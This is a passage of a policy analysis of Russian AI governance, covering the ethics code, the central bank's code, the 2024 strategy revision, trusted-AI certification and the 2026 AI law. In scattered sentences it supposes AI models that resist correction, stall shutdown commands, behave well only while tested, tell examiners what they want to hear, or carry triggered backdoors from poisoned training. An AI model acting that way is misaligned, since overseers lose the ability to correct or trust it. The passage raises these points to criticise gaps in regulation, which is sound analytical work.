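In July 2024 Neznamov summed up the commission's first two years. According to AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024), he listed more than 20 rounds of signing, the new participants, two declarations, the working groups' recommendations and the upcoming White Paper. He did not list the risk assessment method called for in the code, although it had been a working group's task since 2022.

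The code also encourages checklists and collections of the best and worst ways of handling ethical problems. Working groups discuss difficult cases, and the White Paper draws on them. But companies have little reason to publish their own failures. Aviation addressed a similar reluctance by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially, and the commission could do the same for companies.

### Signatories abroad

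The Alliance began promoting the code abroad early, presenting the text to Uzbekistan's advisory council on AI in 2022. It signed up 15 foreign companies at the Russia–Africa forum in 2023 and later agreed a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran. The largest step came at the Global Digital Forum in 2025, where AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reports that 33 organisations from 22 countries joined. Most of the countries were in Africa and Asia, but they also included Cuba, Serbia, Portugal and the United Kingdom.

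The foreign register lists signatories from almost 40 countries. Many are small technology firms, consultancies, charities or business associations, such as Startup Campus in Indonesia, Digital Niger and the Ghana-Russia Center for Commerce and Relations. Others include universities in Uganda, Ethiopia and Kyrgyzstan, and a communications ministry, probably Syria's. Belarus has at least 11 entries, mostly state universities and research institutes, but also a bank in the Sber group. The register lists four organisations twice, so the number of distinct signatories is a little below 84.

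No leading American, Chinese or European developer of AI models is among the foreign signatories, so the foreign signatures add very little influence over how people build the most capable systems. They can still matter for how people use AI. For example, a Ugandan university that buys a system to mark exams has to decide whether a lecturer should check the results.

Signatories have commercial and diplomatic reasons to join the code. When RUSSOFT joined in 2024, its president, Valentin Makarov, said that Russian firms could not become leaders by selling only on the small domestic market. He wanted partnerships with the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and China, and common standards and rules for AI. A foreign customer that has accepted the Russian code may find a Russian supplier easier to approve. The Alliance also presented the 33 new signatures as strengthening the position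 of "Russia and its partners" in the world technology market.

The Foreign Ministry has hosted a meeting of the code's ethics committee. It also has an ongoing link to the commission through MGIMO, the university it runs to train diplomats. Anna Abramova, who directs MGIMO's AI centre, sits on the commission and co-chairs the working group on risk assessment.

Foreign signatories have their own forum, an International Expert Council with 40 members from 23 countries. Fadwa AlBawardi, who runs a consultancy in Saudi Arabia, and Sergey Kladko of Neimark University in Nizhny Novgorod lead it. The council is preparing a document on how different cultures interpret shared ethical principles. The document could help developers avoid offending users in other countries. Depending on what the members write, it could also give governments grounds to treat censorship as a local interpretation of ethics.

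### Later codes for particular fields

By July 2024, leading companies had signed two follow-up declarations to the code. One covers the responsible development and use of generative AI services, which few people had in mind in 2021, and the other covers responsible AI exports. A code for medicine followed on 25 April 2025. The draft code for education is meant as a sector annex to the national code.

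The most detailed of these texts is the Bank of Russia's code for the financial market (2025). It is only a recommendation, but its provisions are easier to check than those of the national code. Under it, the nurse whose loan application was rejected by a bank's model could ask an employee to review the decision. The bank should also explain what she would have to do to get the loan. It may withhold the explanation if it has reason to think that telling her would make the AI less effective. This exception is presumably meant to stop people from gaming the model.

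The central bank's code lists nationality, language, race, religion and political membership as factors that AI should not take into account. The list is open-ended, but it leaves out sex and age, which the national code mentions. This may be because insurers and lenders often use them to estimate risk.

On the management of risk, the central bank recommends that a firm:

- keep a central list of its AI models and give each one a level of risk;
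- have employees check the decisions of high-risk systems;
- record every harmful incident, with its causes and what the firm did about it;
- let staff and clients report incidents and complain;
- be ready for employees to take over important work if the AI fails.

If the model at the nurse's bank wrongly refused 300 people, the incident record should show it, and a supervisor could ask to see that record. The weak point is how a firm sets the risk level. The suggested factors include the firm's own possible losses, damage to its reputation and the number of clients affected, but not how badly a mistake could hurt a single client.

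The Bank of Russia, which wrote this code, also licenses and inspects banks, so they are likely to take even its advice seriously. The Alliance has no comparable power over its members.

### Whether signing changes anything

The closest thing to evidence is the MGIMO Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 80 small and medium-sized IT companies in and around Moscow. It found that 49% were unfamiliar with the Russian code and 82.5% budgeted nothing for ethics. The companies were active users of AI, since 60% carried out one to three AI projects a year. The main obstacles were a lack of resources and a lack of regulatory incentives.

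The researchers found the companies through newsletters, industry events and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical. With 80 companies, even a random sample could be off by about 11 percentage points. They also focused on firms with little involvement in AI ethics, which probably made the code seem less well known than it is across the industry. Still, a centre whose director sits on the code's commission had no obvious reason to make the code look obscure. Moscow is also where a Russian IT company is most likely to have heard of the code.

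The survey measures awareness and spending, and it does not compare signatories with other firms. A better test would follow companies before and after they joined and count how many appointed an ethics officer, how many assessed their products' risks, and how many delayed or changed a product as a result. The commission's working group on effectiveness could collect these figures through the ethics officers. Until then, the number of signatories measures only how widely the Alliance has spread the code.

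The code's effect may also be small. Leushina and Karpov found in 2022 that most of the Russian code's principles resemble those in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and they questioned whether anyone could put such norms into practice. A company that already accepts these widely shared principles gives up little by signing the code.

Supporters of self-regulation argued at the commission's July 2024 meeting that soft rules let the Russian industry develop quickly, especially compared with countries that regulate AI strictly, and that the Alliance gives business and government a place to agree on common approaches. Companies know their systems better than officials do, and a recommendation is easier to correct than a law. On the trolley problem, for example, the signatories rejected a first draft that a ministry might have put straight into a regulation.

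Senator Irina Rukavishnikova, who had said in 2021 that the code's principles should develop into legal norms, saw the mass signing of 2024 as a step towards this. In her view, the growing number of participants makes the norms universal, and the norms may become the basis for federal laws. But most of the organisations that joined that day were associates, which have no part in applying the code, so their signatures are weak evidence that the norms work in practice. A legislator would need to know that before making the norms compulsory.

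The obvious objection is that the companies oversee themselves. Sberbank helped found the Alliance, sells AI, and employs both the commission's chair and its executive secretary. Competition offers some protection, since Yandex and Sberbank would each gain if the other were caught in a serious breach. But either could be the subject of the next complaint, which gives both a reason to keep the procedure lenient.

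On the day of the signing, Yury Zhdanov called for a state regulator as well as international treaties. Such a regulator could demand test records that an ethics officer cannot get, and could order a company to switch off a system. But it would not automatically be independent, because the state was Sberbank's majority owner and wants Russia to lead in AI. It would need protection from pressure to allow the bank's products.

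## The 2024 revision of the strategy

Putin signed amendments to the 2019 strategy on 15 February 2024. He gave generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, as the main reason for rewriting it. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, had made the technology familiar to the public in late 2022. The amendments set numerical targets, whereas CSET had described the 2019 goals as qualitative. They also require "trusted" AI wherever a failure could damage Russia's security. The strategy's three overall goals stayed the same.

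### Generative AI and foreign suppliers

Putin announced the new edition at an AI conference on 24 November 2023. Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* reports that he promised substantial amendments because the technology was growing so quickly, and that he put wider research on generative AI and large language models first. He also promised more supercomputer capacity and wanted Russia to become one of the "most comfortable jurisdictions in the world" for developing AI, according to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (2023). Developers usually prefer light rules, so the speech gave the drafters little reason to write strict rules.

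Putin used the same speech to attack Western dominance in AI. A government may object to foreign models because the supplier could cut off access, or because the models' answers reflect the texts and training that their developers chose. A Russian pupil who asks an American chatbot about the war in Ukraine will probably get an answer that the Kremlin rejects. A domestic model solves both problems for the government, but it doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI, since a model trained in Russia can also resist correction.

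*Правовое регулирование ИИ* (2024), mednet.ru's slide summary of Russian AI law, lists several figures from the revised strategy on how fast the field was moving. Some models in 2022 already had more than a trillion parameters, and search companies were announcing products based on large models within weeks of the research being published. The drafters present this pace as a competitive challenge, but it is also a safety problem, because a few weeks leave little time to find out how a new model behaves.

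Businesses helped revise the strategy, as they had helped write the original in 2019. Evgeny Osadchuk of Digital Economy, which represents companies and researchers in their dealings with the government, reports in *On the Main Trends for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) that the organisation's AI working group took an active part in the revision in 2023. The group also includes federal officials.

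### Sanctions and shortages

The 2024 revision is franker about Russia's weaknesses than the 2019 strategy. TASS quotes a new passage that blames a new set of challenges on the economic changes of 2022 and 2023, including "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries". "Unfriendly" is Russia's official label for states that have imposed sanctions on it. The revision lists a lack of computing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI products, and too few skilled staff and innovative research projects. It attributes the restrictions on access to AI technology to unfair competition, without mentioning the invasion of Ukraine.

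The revised text also gives figures that show how far Russia was behind the leading countries. About 1% of job advertisements in Russia were for work in AI, compared with 2% in the United States. In developed countries, 50 to 60% of large organisations were using AI, according to consultants' surveys. Investors worldwide put $92 billion into AI companies in 2022, 1.7 times as much as in 2019.

Outside observers largely agreed with the diagnosis. Seven months later, bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) warned that shortages of investment, equipment and personnel could block the strategy. These shortages worsen one another. A researcher who waits months for processor time may take a job abroad, and a firm that loses its best researchers has a weaker case for investment.

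Scarce computing power both helps and harms safety. It delays Russian developers in training very capable models, but testing a model also takes processors, and a company with too few will be tempted to use them all for training.

### Definitions, and what became of strong AI

Decree No. 124 contains new definitions of terms including "dataset", "artificial intelligence model", "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence", DataGuidance reports. Osadchuk explains the terms for large models. A large foundation model has at least one billion parameters and can do many different tasks. A large language model interprets and creates text, while a large generative model can also handle images, video and other kinds of data.

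The threshold of one billion parameters matters because the 2026 law uses it again. It is low, since a model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop. Parameter count is also a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because a well-trained small model can outperform a much larger one from a few years earlier.

Creating strong AI remains an aim. Osadchuk writes that the revised strategy includes forming the conditions to create it, which continues the 2019 research programme. In the same article, based on a talk from September 2024, he calls strong AI an ideal that is still out of reach. Models have improved so much since then that policymakers can no longer safely assume this.

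It is less clear whether the revision kept the warning in paragraph 9 of the 2019 text that solving the problem of strong AI might have "negative consequences". Osadchuk does not mention the warning and lists only benefits of strong AI, such as carrying knowledge from one field to another, proposing hypotheses, modelling social change and setting out the arguments in ethical disputes. But he was writing about AI as a tool for researchers, so his omission is weak evidence that the drafters removed the warning. The mednet.ru summary covers the principles, tasks and targets in some detail but does not mention strong AI, so strong AI evidently has no principle or main target of its own.

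### From seven principles to eleven

The general principles grew from seven to eleven. The drafters also added a separate set of seven principles for anyone who writes laws on AI, in paragraph 51(10). The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and harm | No deliberate harm; prevent and minimise the risk of negative consequences | Security stays on the list; a second principle of protectedness joins it; security also heads the principles for lawmakers |
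| Human control | Let AI take certain decisions, except those that might infringe people's rights; authorities keep public-safety functions | Do not delegate responsible moral choice to AI, including any decision that can affect life or health |
| Responsibility | No separate principle | A person or company always answers for the results |
| Transparency | Explainable systems; equal access to information about algorithms | Transparency stays; openness and accessibility, and reliable source data, join it |
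| Economy | Technological sovereignty, links between research and industry, competition, "reasonable thrift" | The first three stay; "most effective use" of AI takes the place of thrift; continuity joins them |
| Trusted AI | No definition | A definition, and compulsory use in some areas |
| Making rules | Avoid "excessive regulation" | Match rules to risk; have AI specialists assess draft rules |

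The rule on harm seems to have changed little. In *От угроз к доверию* (2025), Andrei Chechulin, a computer security researcher in St Petersburg, presents banning deliberate harm and minimising risks as an emphasis of the 2024 decree, but he gives the 2019 principle in almost identical words on the same slide.

The new principle of protectedness, *zashchishchyonnost*, could be useful because Russian otherwise uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, distinguishes the two terms in its *Рекомендации для государств – членов ОДКБ* (2024). Its summary of UNESCO's advice on AI ethics uses *bezopasnost* for the risk of unintended harm and *zashchishchyonnost* for the risk of cyberattack. If the strategy had followed this usage, *bezopasnost* could have been reserved for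 accidents and loss of control.

They did not keep to it in paragraph 51(10). Its first principle is *bezopasnost*, which *Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in Ensuring National Security* (Zharova, 2025) cites for the rule that developers must meet the *information security* requirements for trusted AI in fields where the technology could damage national security. Information security is necessary, but the principle gives lawmakers little guidance on a system that fails to follow its operators' instructions even though nobody has attacked it.

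### Decisions about life and health

The principle of responsibility adopts clause 3.2 of the ethics code, under which AI actors must not leave "responsible moral choice" to a machine. The 2024 revision adds that moral choice includes any decision that can affect a person's life or health.

Read literally, this would stop much existing technology. Some insulin pumps measure a diabetic's blood sugar every few minutes and adjust the dose automatically. Each adjustment affects the patient's health, so the patient would have to approve every one, even while asleep. The driverless lorries on the M-11 motorway would also have to stop, since a decision about when to brake can kill somebody. The government had approved those lorries in 2022 and gave no sign of wanting to take them off the road.

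The drafters probably meant something narrower, such as a doctor choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. A lawmaker could apply the principle in that sense, but would have to decide where moral choice ends and routine adjustment begins, with no criterion from the drafters. Companies don't break the law by ignoring the principle, because it is addressed to people who write rules.

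Even on the strict reading, the principle governs who decides but does not require that anyone be able to interrupt the system. A hospital could require a doctor to sign every treatment plan its AI proposes and still have no way to shut the AI down if it started altering patients' records. The 2019 rule on delegated decisions had the same weakness.

The revision also calls for an interdepartmental council on the safe use of AI within the government commission on digital development. It would be the first body in the strategy with safety as its main subject. Its value depends on who sits on it and whether it can demand information from developers. The revision also adds a principle of qualified expert assessment, which requires AI specialists to examine new legal rules on AI. This should catch requirements that nobody can meet, but it also gives the industry another chance to weaken rules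 it dislikes, because many of the best specialists work for the companies those rules would bind.

### What must be trusted, and where

Paragraph 5 of the decree defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet security standards and whose developers have taken account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. Their use must also exclude the possibility of harming people, violating their basic rights or damaging the interests of society and the state.

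This last condition is stronger than anything in the ethics code. It covers accidents, misuse and loss of control, since all of these can harm people. But no useful technology can meet it. A model that reads X-rays will sometimes miss a tumour, and even the most careful developer can only make such errors rare. Officials therefore have to replace the condition with one they can check, and how much the definition protects people depends on the condition they choose.

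The revised strategy requires or promotes trusted AI in different ways, depending on where an organisation uses it:

- In fields where AI could damage Russia's security, organisations have to use trusted AI. The government is to draw up a list of these fields.
- For critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems of sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health care, the drafters call for compulsory certification of AI products.
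- Public authorities are to introduce trusted AI, with ready-made products that a central developer distributes. GosTech, the state's shared digital platform, is to supply the infrastructure. Federal bodies will also get a "minimum recommended standard" for using AI, an odd phrase, since nobody has to meet a recommended minimum.
- For other companies and sole traders, certification is voluntary.

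A railway that lets AI route its freight trains would therefore need a certificate, but a start-up would not need one for an AI agent that reads email, makes payments and writes software on a million private computers, unless it sold the agent to an organisation in a protected sector. The drafters based the requirement on where the AI is used. This makes sense for most failures, because a wrong answer does more damage in railway signalling than in a recipe app. It works badly for a capable general-purpose agent, which could reach a railway's systems from outside. Certifying the railway's own software would do little to prevent that.

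The term also has a role in foreign policy. The revised strategy calls for a "single space" of trusted AI technologies in which Russia leads international and regional cooperation. A Russian certificate would then help Russian firms sell abroad, which gives officials a commercial reason to issue certificates freely.

### Ethics without a definition

Zharova, a lawyer at the Russian Academy of Sciences, searched Russian legislation, technical standards and the ethics code for explanations of the three principles that developers of trusted AI have to respect. The Parliamentary Assembly counted 111 national standards on AI in August 2024, but Zharova found only 61 on the standards agency's website six months later. She concluded that these sources explain non-discrimination and objectivity, but that none of them, including the ethics code, explains ethics.

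In practice, a testing laboratory cannot check whether a model was developed "ethically" until an authority specifies what that means, though it can compare the model's error rates for men and women. Zharova suggests replacing ethics with socially responsible conduct, which the code does describe. That would at least give the term a source, but the code's description is itself mostly about attitudes, such as being aware of possible harm.

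Zharova also expects the state always to choose national security over non-discrimination when the two conflict. A border service, for example, might want its software to pick out travellers by nationality, which an ordinary developer of trusted AI should avoid. If she is right, non-discrimination, one of the three principles, is weakest in the fields where trusted AI is compulsory.

An older definition adds to the confusion. The national standard GOST R 59276-2020, which Chechulin quotes, defines trust as the confidence of users, and where necessary of regulators, that a system can do its tasks with the required quality. A trusted system is one in which they have this confidence, so a dangerous system with satisfied users qualifies. The decree's definition is much better because it depends on what the system does to people, although it is impossible to meet.

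### The security consortium and its scoring problem

In May 2024, specialists formed a consortium for research into the security of AI technologies. Chechulin, a member, sorts the threats to an AI system in his 2025 slides by whether they affect its data, model or software. Attackers may poison the training data with false examples, steal the trained model, hide malicious code in it, or feed it inputs designed to mislead it. He also lists ordinary faults, such as outdated data and unpredictable results. Part of his framework comes from NIST, the American standards agency, so Russian researchers still borrow American ideas on AI risk despite the policy of technological sovereignty.

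Vartan Padaryan of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming chairs a working group on secure AI development, which probably belongs to the same consortium. In *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* (2025) he lists more than 20 participants, including the Academy of Cryptography, the digital ministry, the bank VTB, several universities and many cybersecurity firms, such as Positive Technologies, InfoWatch and Solar Security. With so many security firms among its members, the group pays most attention to attackers. Padaryan argues that laws alone cannot make AI trustworthy and that developers need tools to find threats at every stage. His institute already offers a platform that automates part of this search.

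Chechulin proposes a state register that would turn trust into a score. Each dataset, model and piece of software in a system gets a mark from 0 to 2. The calculation takes the lowest mark for data (*D*), for models (*M*) and for software (*S*), and combines them as follows, with weights *w* that add up to one:

Trust = 3 × (*w*₁*D* + *w*₂*M* + *w*₃*S*)

The score ranges from 0 to 6. A system that scores 3 could serve as a chatbot in a controlled setting. A system that scores 6 could be used in critical conditions without restrictions. Chechulin's examples of such conditions include autopilots, medical diagnosis, defence and the control of critical infrastructure. Unrestricted use in these areas would be hard to reconcile with the strategy's principle that AI must take no decision affecting life or health.

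Taking the lowest mark in each category is a good precaution, because one bad dataset can spoil a system. But the mark for a model is an average of six criteria: its owner, the openness of its code, correct functioning, legal compliance, resistance to attack, and reliability. Suppose a model behaves unpredictably and gets zero for reliability, but gets the full two points for each of the other five criteria. With equal weights, its mark is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 out of 2. If the data and software also get full marks, the whole system scores about 5.7 out of 6, which Chechulin classes as a high level of trust. A minimum mark for every criterion would prevent this.

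None of the six criteria covers whether people can stop or correct the model. Reliability comes closest, but a model that delayed every shutdown command by ten minutes would be perfectly predictable. Chechulin could easily add such a criterion, but testing it would be harder because a capable model might recognise the test and comply only while it lasted.

This difficulty is behind a wider dispute about what the state should require. In *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (2026), Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov argue that requirements for trusted AI must match what existing technology can check. They report that people already ignore proposals for self-regulation and legislation that lack clear criteria and tools. Their institute has drafted a standard for developing AI software securely. They are right that a rule nobody can verify soon becomes a formality. But if officials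 require only what they can already measure, their rules will protect data well but omit loss of control, because the tests for it are the least mature. Officials could avoid this by funding research on those tests and keeping the most capable systems out of critical uses until the tests work.

### Targets for 2030

The 2019 strategy had asked for a "significant increase" in many things. The revision replaced this with ten main indicators, each with a baseline for 2022:

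| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined peak power of AI supercomputers | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| Addition to GDP from using AI | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles, cumulative |
| Yearly sales of AI development services | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles |
| Yearly spending by organisations on adopting and using AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
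| Papers a year at top-ranked AI conferences | 113 | 450 |
| Articles a year in top-quartile journals | 103 | 450 |
| University graduates in AI a year | 3,048 | 15,500 |
| Workers who can use AI | 5% | 80% |
| Priority sectors with a high readiness for AI | 12% | 95% |
| Citizens' trust in AI | 55% | at least 80% |

Институт развития информационного общества's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024) gives the best-known of these numbers, a gain to the economy of "up to" 11.2 trillion roubles. This is a cumulative total, though it is easy to misread as an annual figure. Spread evenly over the eight years from 2023 to 2030, it would be up to 1.4 trillion a year. The gain is also hard to verify afterwards, because that requires an estimate of what the economy would have produced without AI.

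Sales of AI services have to grow fivefold, or by about 22% a year. TASS put the target of 60 billion roubles at $656 million at the February 2024 exchange rate, a small sum for a country that wants to be among the leaders. The target is easier to meet than it looks if officials do not adjust it for inflation, because rising prices will account for part of the growth.

Under the revised strategy, Russia's computing power has to grow nearly fourteenfold, to one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second. If the drafters meant the low-precision arithmetic used to train AI, about a thousand Nvidia H100 processors, a 2022 model, would be enough. Russia would need many times that number if they meant the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. Either way, one exaflop is far less than a single leading American developer has.

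### Setting a target for trust

A target for public trust has some justification. People who distrust a good diagnostic system may refuse a scan that would have saved their lives. Public opinion can also show officials where AI has worked badly for people. If trust rises because products have become safer, the indicator reflects a real improvement.

But advertising could raise this indicator as easily as it could have raised the trust index planned in 2020. Suppose a pharmacy chatbot gives the wrong dose in 10 out of 100 answers. If 55% of customers follow its advice without checking, between five and six in every hundred take the wrong dose. If an advertising campaign then raises this share to 80% while the chatbot stays the same, the government meets its target, but eight in every hundred customers take the wrong dose.

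The target also discourages openness about accidents. An honest report on a serious accident will usually lower trust, at least for a while, so a ministry that has to show a rise each year has a reason to keep the report short or delay it, even though other developers need to read it. This incentive is more dangerous for loss of control, because early incidents may be the only warning.

People need to trust an AI system only as much as its reliability warrants. Researchers could measure this by giving volunteers a mixture of correct and incorrect answers from a system and recording how often they accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. A better-informed public would do both more often, while one that was simply more trusting would accept more answers of both kinds.

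None of the ten main indicators measures safety. The spending, skills and readiness indicators measure how much AI people use, and the trust indicator measures how they feel about it. The revision did make it possible to measure the share of AI systems in critical infrastructure that have passed certification. Officials could also publish the number of serious incidents, or the share of high-risk systems that an operator managed to shut down in an unannounced test. Each of these indicators would be flawed, since companies might hide incidents or prepare for the test, but any of them would at least require a ministry to ask about safety once a year.

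### Progress so far

The figures for research are mixed. The science ministry counted 165 journal articles for 2024, well above the baseline of 103 and roughly on course for the target of 450. It also counted 111 conference papers, slightly below the baseline of 113 and short of the 160 or so that steady growth towards the target would have required. The comparison is rough, because the ministry may have counted only part of the country's papers or used a different list of conferences. But AI researchers usually publish first at conferences, so a lack of growth there would be a bad sign.

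The network of state-backed research centres has grown slowly. Osadchuk counted 12 in early 2025, including one at the Institute for System Programming that specialises in trusted AI. In a 2026 presentation, the economy ministry (Минэкономразвития России) mentioned 13 leading centres. Certification has moved even more slowly. In 2025, the only scheme Neznamov and colleagues found was still the voluntary one.

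The economy ministry's presentation also divides the world into three groups. The United States and China lead. In the second group, Russia, India, the European Union, South Korea and Japan "are trying to catch up". By this account, Russia had not reached the leading position promised in the strategy since 2019. Another edition of the strategy was proposed in November 2026.

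## The 2026 AI law and the proposed new edition of the strategy

The strategy and the code gave Russian developers many principles but few legal duties. Lawmakers tried to change this in 2025 with a strict draft, but the law that Putin signed on 26 July 2026 mainly supports the industry. Four months later, he proposed a new edition of the strategy and, in the same speech, warned about neural networks that evade bans.

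### A ban that disappeared

In April 2025 the State Duma was discussing a draft law "On Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Russia". According to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?*, the draft would have banned systems with an "unacceptable level of risk", sorted neural networks into risk classes and introduced compulsory state certification. It would also have made developers liable for harm to life, health or property and required AI systems to be labelled.

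A binding ban would have gone further than anything in the strategy or the code, but it might have done little about loss of control. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also has a category of unacceptable risk, which covers practices such as social scoring and manipulation. If the Russian drafters meant something similar, their ban would have applied to harmful uses of AI without restricting very capable systems themselves.

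Andrei Svintsov, a deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, wanted to begin with labelling. Other experts objected that hasty, strict rules would restrict companies and users and could set Russian technology back.

The government then wrote its own bill on the principles of "state regulation" of AI. Its first version covered the entire AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The presidential council that reviews civil legislation criticised it, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

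By 22 June 2026, officials had replaced most of that text. Татар-информ's *В России подготовили обновленный законопроект о поддержке ИИ* (2026) describes a bill of 13 pages and 13 articles, with "support" in its title instead of "regulation". The main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft of April 2025 | Government's first version | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems in general | The whole AI market | Large foundation models with at least one billion parameters |
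| Categories | By level of risk, with a ban on the worst | More than two categories of model | By origin: sovereign and national |
| Labelling | Compulsory | Compulsory for AI content | Developers and platforms must let users label AI content |
| Harm caused by AI | Developers are liable | Separate rules for developers and owners of AI services | Left to later acts |

The government also removed the rules on AI data centres and most of the copyright rules. Neither www1.ru's account of the 2025 draft nor Татар-информ's list of deletions mentions a rule on human control, so the government probably did not remove one in redrafting.

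Chulpan Gossamova, head of Digital Economy, the business organisation that had helped revise the strategy, defends the narrower scope in RT's *В России подготовили новую версию законопроекта об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). She argues that concentrating on large foundation models frees small products from excessive regulation. This is a good reason to exempt a shop's recommendation software, but it doesn't explain why the drafters also dropped the liability rules for the largest models, whose developers can best afford insurance and lawyers.

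The council's criticism might be a better explanation, since liability belongs to civil law and a badly written special rule could conflict with the Civil Code. The AI Alliance also says it contributed to the bill, and most of its members would have had to pay to meet the duties that were dropped.

The government sent the bill to the Duma on 25 June, according to Ведомости's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). Deputies passed it in its second and third readings on 8 July, less than two weeks later, which left people outside the government and the industry little time to study a text that had just changed so much.

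### Which models the law covers

Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law defines a large foundation model as a program that has at least one billion parameters and whose main characteristics include performing many intellectual tasks at a human level. The program provides information, makes decisions or forecasts results to meet goals that a person has set.

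The first condition is easy to check but also easy to avoid. A developer could build an agent from ten models of 900 million parameters each, and none would reach the threshold, even if together they did the work of one large model. The second condition is vague. Modern models outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do, so a developer could argue that its model does not work "at a human level". The definition also assumes that a person sets the system's goals. This is usually true of the overall task, but an agent chooses many intermediate goals itself, and a loss of control would probably begin with those.

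The law distinguishes sovereign models from national ones. Under the June text, a model counted as sovereign only if a Russian legal entity developed all of it and ran it on infrastructure in Russia. A national model could include open-source components if a Russian company did most of the development. Гончарук reports that the signed law allows national models to use open foreign components but limits sovereign models to domestic ones.

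It may be very hard to build a sovereign model if "components" include the software used for training. The Institute for System Programming, which produces security tools for Russian AI, offers developers two "trusted" training frameworks, TrustFlow and TrustTorch. According to Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, these are based on TensorFlow and PyTorch, which originated at Google and Meta. An official who interprets the term strictly could exclude every model trained with them. If officials count only what ends up in the finished model, Sber or Yandex could reach the higher category with a model they had trained from scratch.

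Both categories are about who made a model and where it came from, and neither depends on how well people can control it.

### Testing a model's values

Sovereign and national models must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". Putin listed these values in Decree No. 809 of November 2022. They include life, dignity, human rights, patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

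Under article 6(5), every model that seeks either status must go through a procedure to confirm that it complies. LINUX.ORG.RU's *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации»* (2026), a post on a Russian software site, calls this probably the law's most unusual innovation, because it tests whether a set of numbers, the model's weights, conforms to moral values.

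In practice, an examiner would test the model's answers. Padaryan and colleagues describe a possible tool for this, SLAVA, an existing collection of about 14,000 tasks on history, social studies, political science and geography, with three levels of sensitivity. The tasks draw on official sources "close to the position" of the Russian state, such as the databases for school-leaving exams. An associated system can reword the questions and test more than 50 models.

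Such a test could show whether a model gives the approved account of a war or a border, but it would reveal much less about what an agent does when it has access to other software. A model could give the approved answers to all 14,000 questions and then delete a hospital's records to free disk space quickly. Putin's list includes the value of human life, so officials could also use the values requirement to demand tests of dangerous behaviour. But they would have to develop those tests first, whereas questions about history are ready to use.

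Values tests can also make a model less truthful. A model trained to avoid answers that officials dislike may learn to give examiners whatever they want to hear, which would make its other answers harder to trust.

### What developers gain

Under the June text, only sovereign and national models could receive state support under the law or be used in critical information infrastructure. Together, these two limits are a strong incentive, because energy companies, banks, railways and hospitals all run such infrastructure. Organisations that already use other models in this infrastructure would get a transition period until 1 September 2032.

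Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said the bill did not restrict the use of foreign neural networks. That is true for a student or a bakery using a foreign chatbot, but the rule for critical infrastructure does restrict such use after the transition. He wanted domestic AI to receive priority support and spread faster in public administration, defence and health care.

The law also lets developers train domestic neural networks on publicly available material without infringing copyright, according to Гончарук. A Russian developer can therefore train on articles on a newspaper's open website without asking the newspaper. This saves developers money and gives Russian models more Russian-language text, but writers and publishers lose some of their power to bargain for payment. The law leaves other copyright questions, such as who owns a picture that a model has made, to later acts.

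Domestic models protect essential services from a foreign supplier cutting off access, but restricting the market creates other risks. The Association of European Businesses' *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) warns companies about antitrust risks. If only two or three developers qualified, a power company that disliked their models would have few alternatives. A fault in one popular model could then affect many essential services at once.

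### A Russian assistant on a Chinese model

Suppose a company in Kazan wants to sell hospitals an assistant that summarises patients' records. It downloads an open Chinese model with 30 billion parameters, trains it further on Russian medical texts and adds software for searching a hospital's archive.

The model is far above the size threshold and performs enough different tasks to count as a large foundation model. It cannot qualify as sovereign because its weights come from China, so the highest category it can reach is national.

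Whether the assistant qualifies as a national model depends on how officials measure the Kazan company's contribution. According to www1.ru, the "key development" of a national model must be Russian. If the Chinese developer used 800,000 processor-hours for the original training and the Kazan company used 4,000 for its own, only about 0.5% of the computing was Russian, and the assistant would fail by that measure. It could pass if officials look at the finished product, because the Kazan company may have written all the medical software and done all the testing with doctors.

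The company also has to confirm the model's values. A Chinese developer will have trained its model to avoid some topics and to follow the Chinese government's position on others. Its answers about the history of the Russian–Chinese border, for example, might differ from those in a Russian textbook, so the company may need to retrain the model on matters unrelated to medicine.

If the assistant gains national status, the company can apply for state support and sell to hospitals that run critical infrastructure. If it doesn't, the company can still sell to other customers, and hospitals that installed the assistant before the new rules may keep it until September 2032.

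National status would give a hospital some protection. The company has its own copy of the weights, so the Chinese developer cannot switch the assistant off. But open weights cannot be inspected the way ordinary program code can. If someone had trained the original model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared, the Kazan company could easily miss this behaviour, and further training might not remove it. A sovereign model avoids this foreign risk, although its own developers could introduce a similar fault by accident.

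### Rules the government still has to write

According to Goncharuk, the law divides powers among the president, the government, federal agencies, state corporations, the Bank of Russia and others. The government has the most important practical task because it sets the requirements for models and the duties of their developers. Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said detailed rules would come through government acts to avoid losing time. LINUX.ORG.RU names the digital ministry as the most likely regulator.

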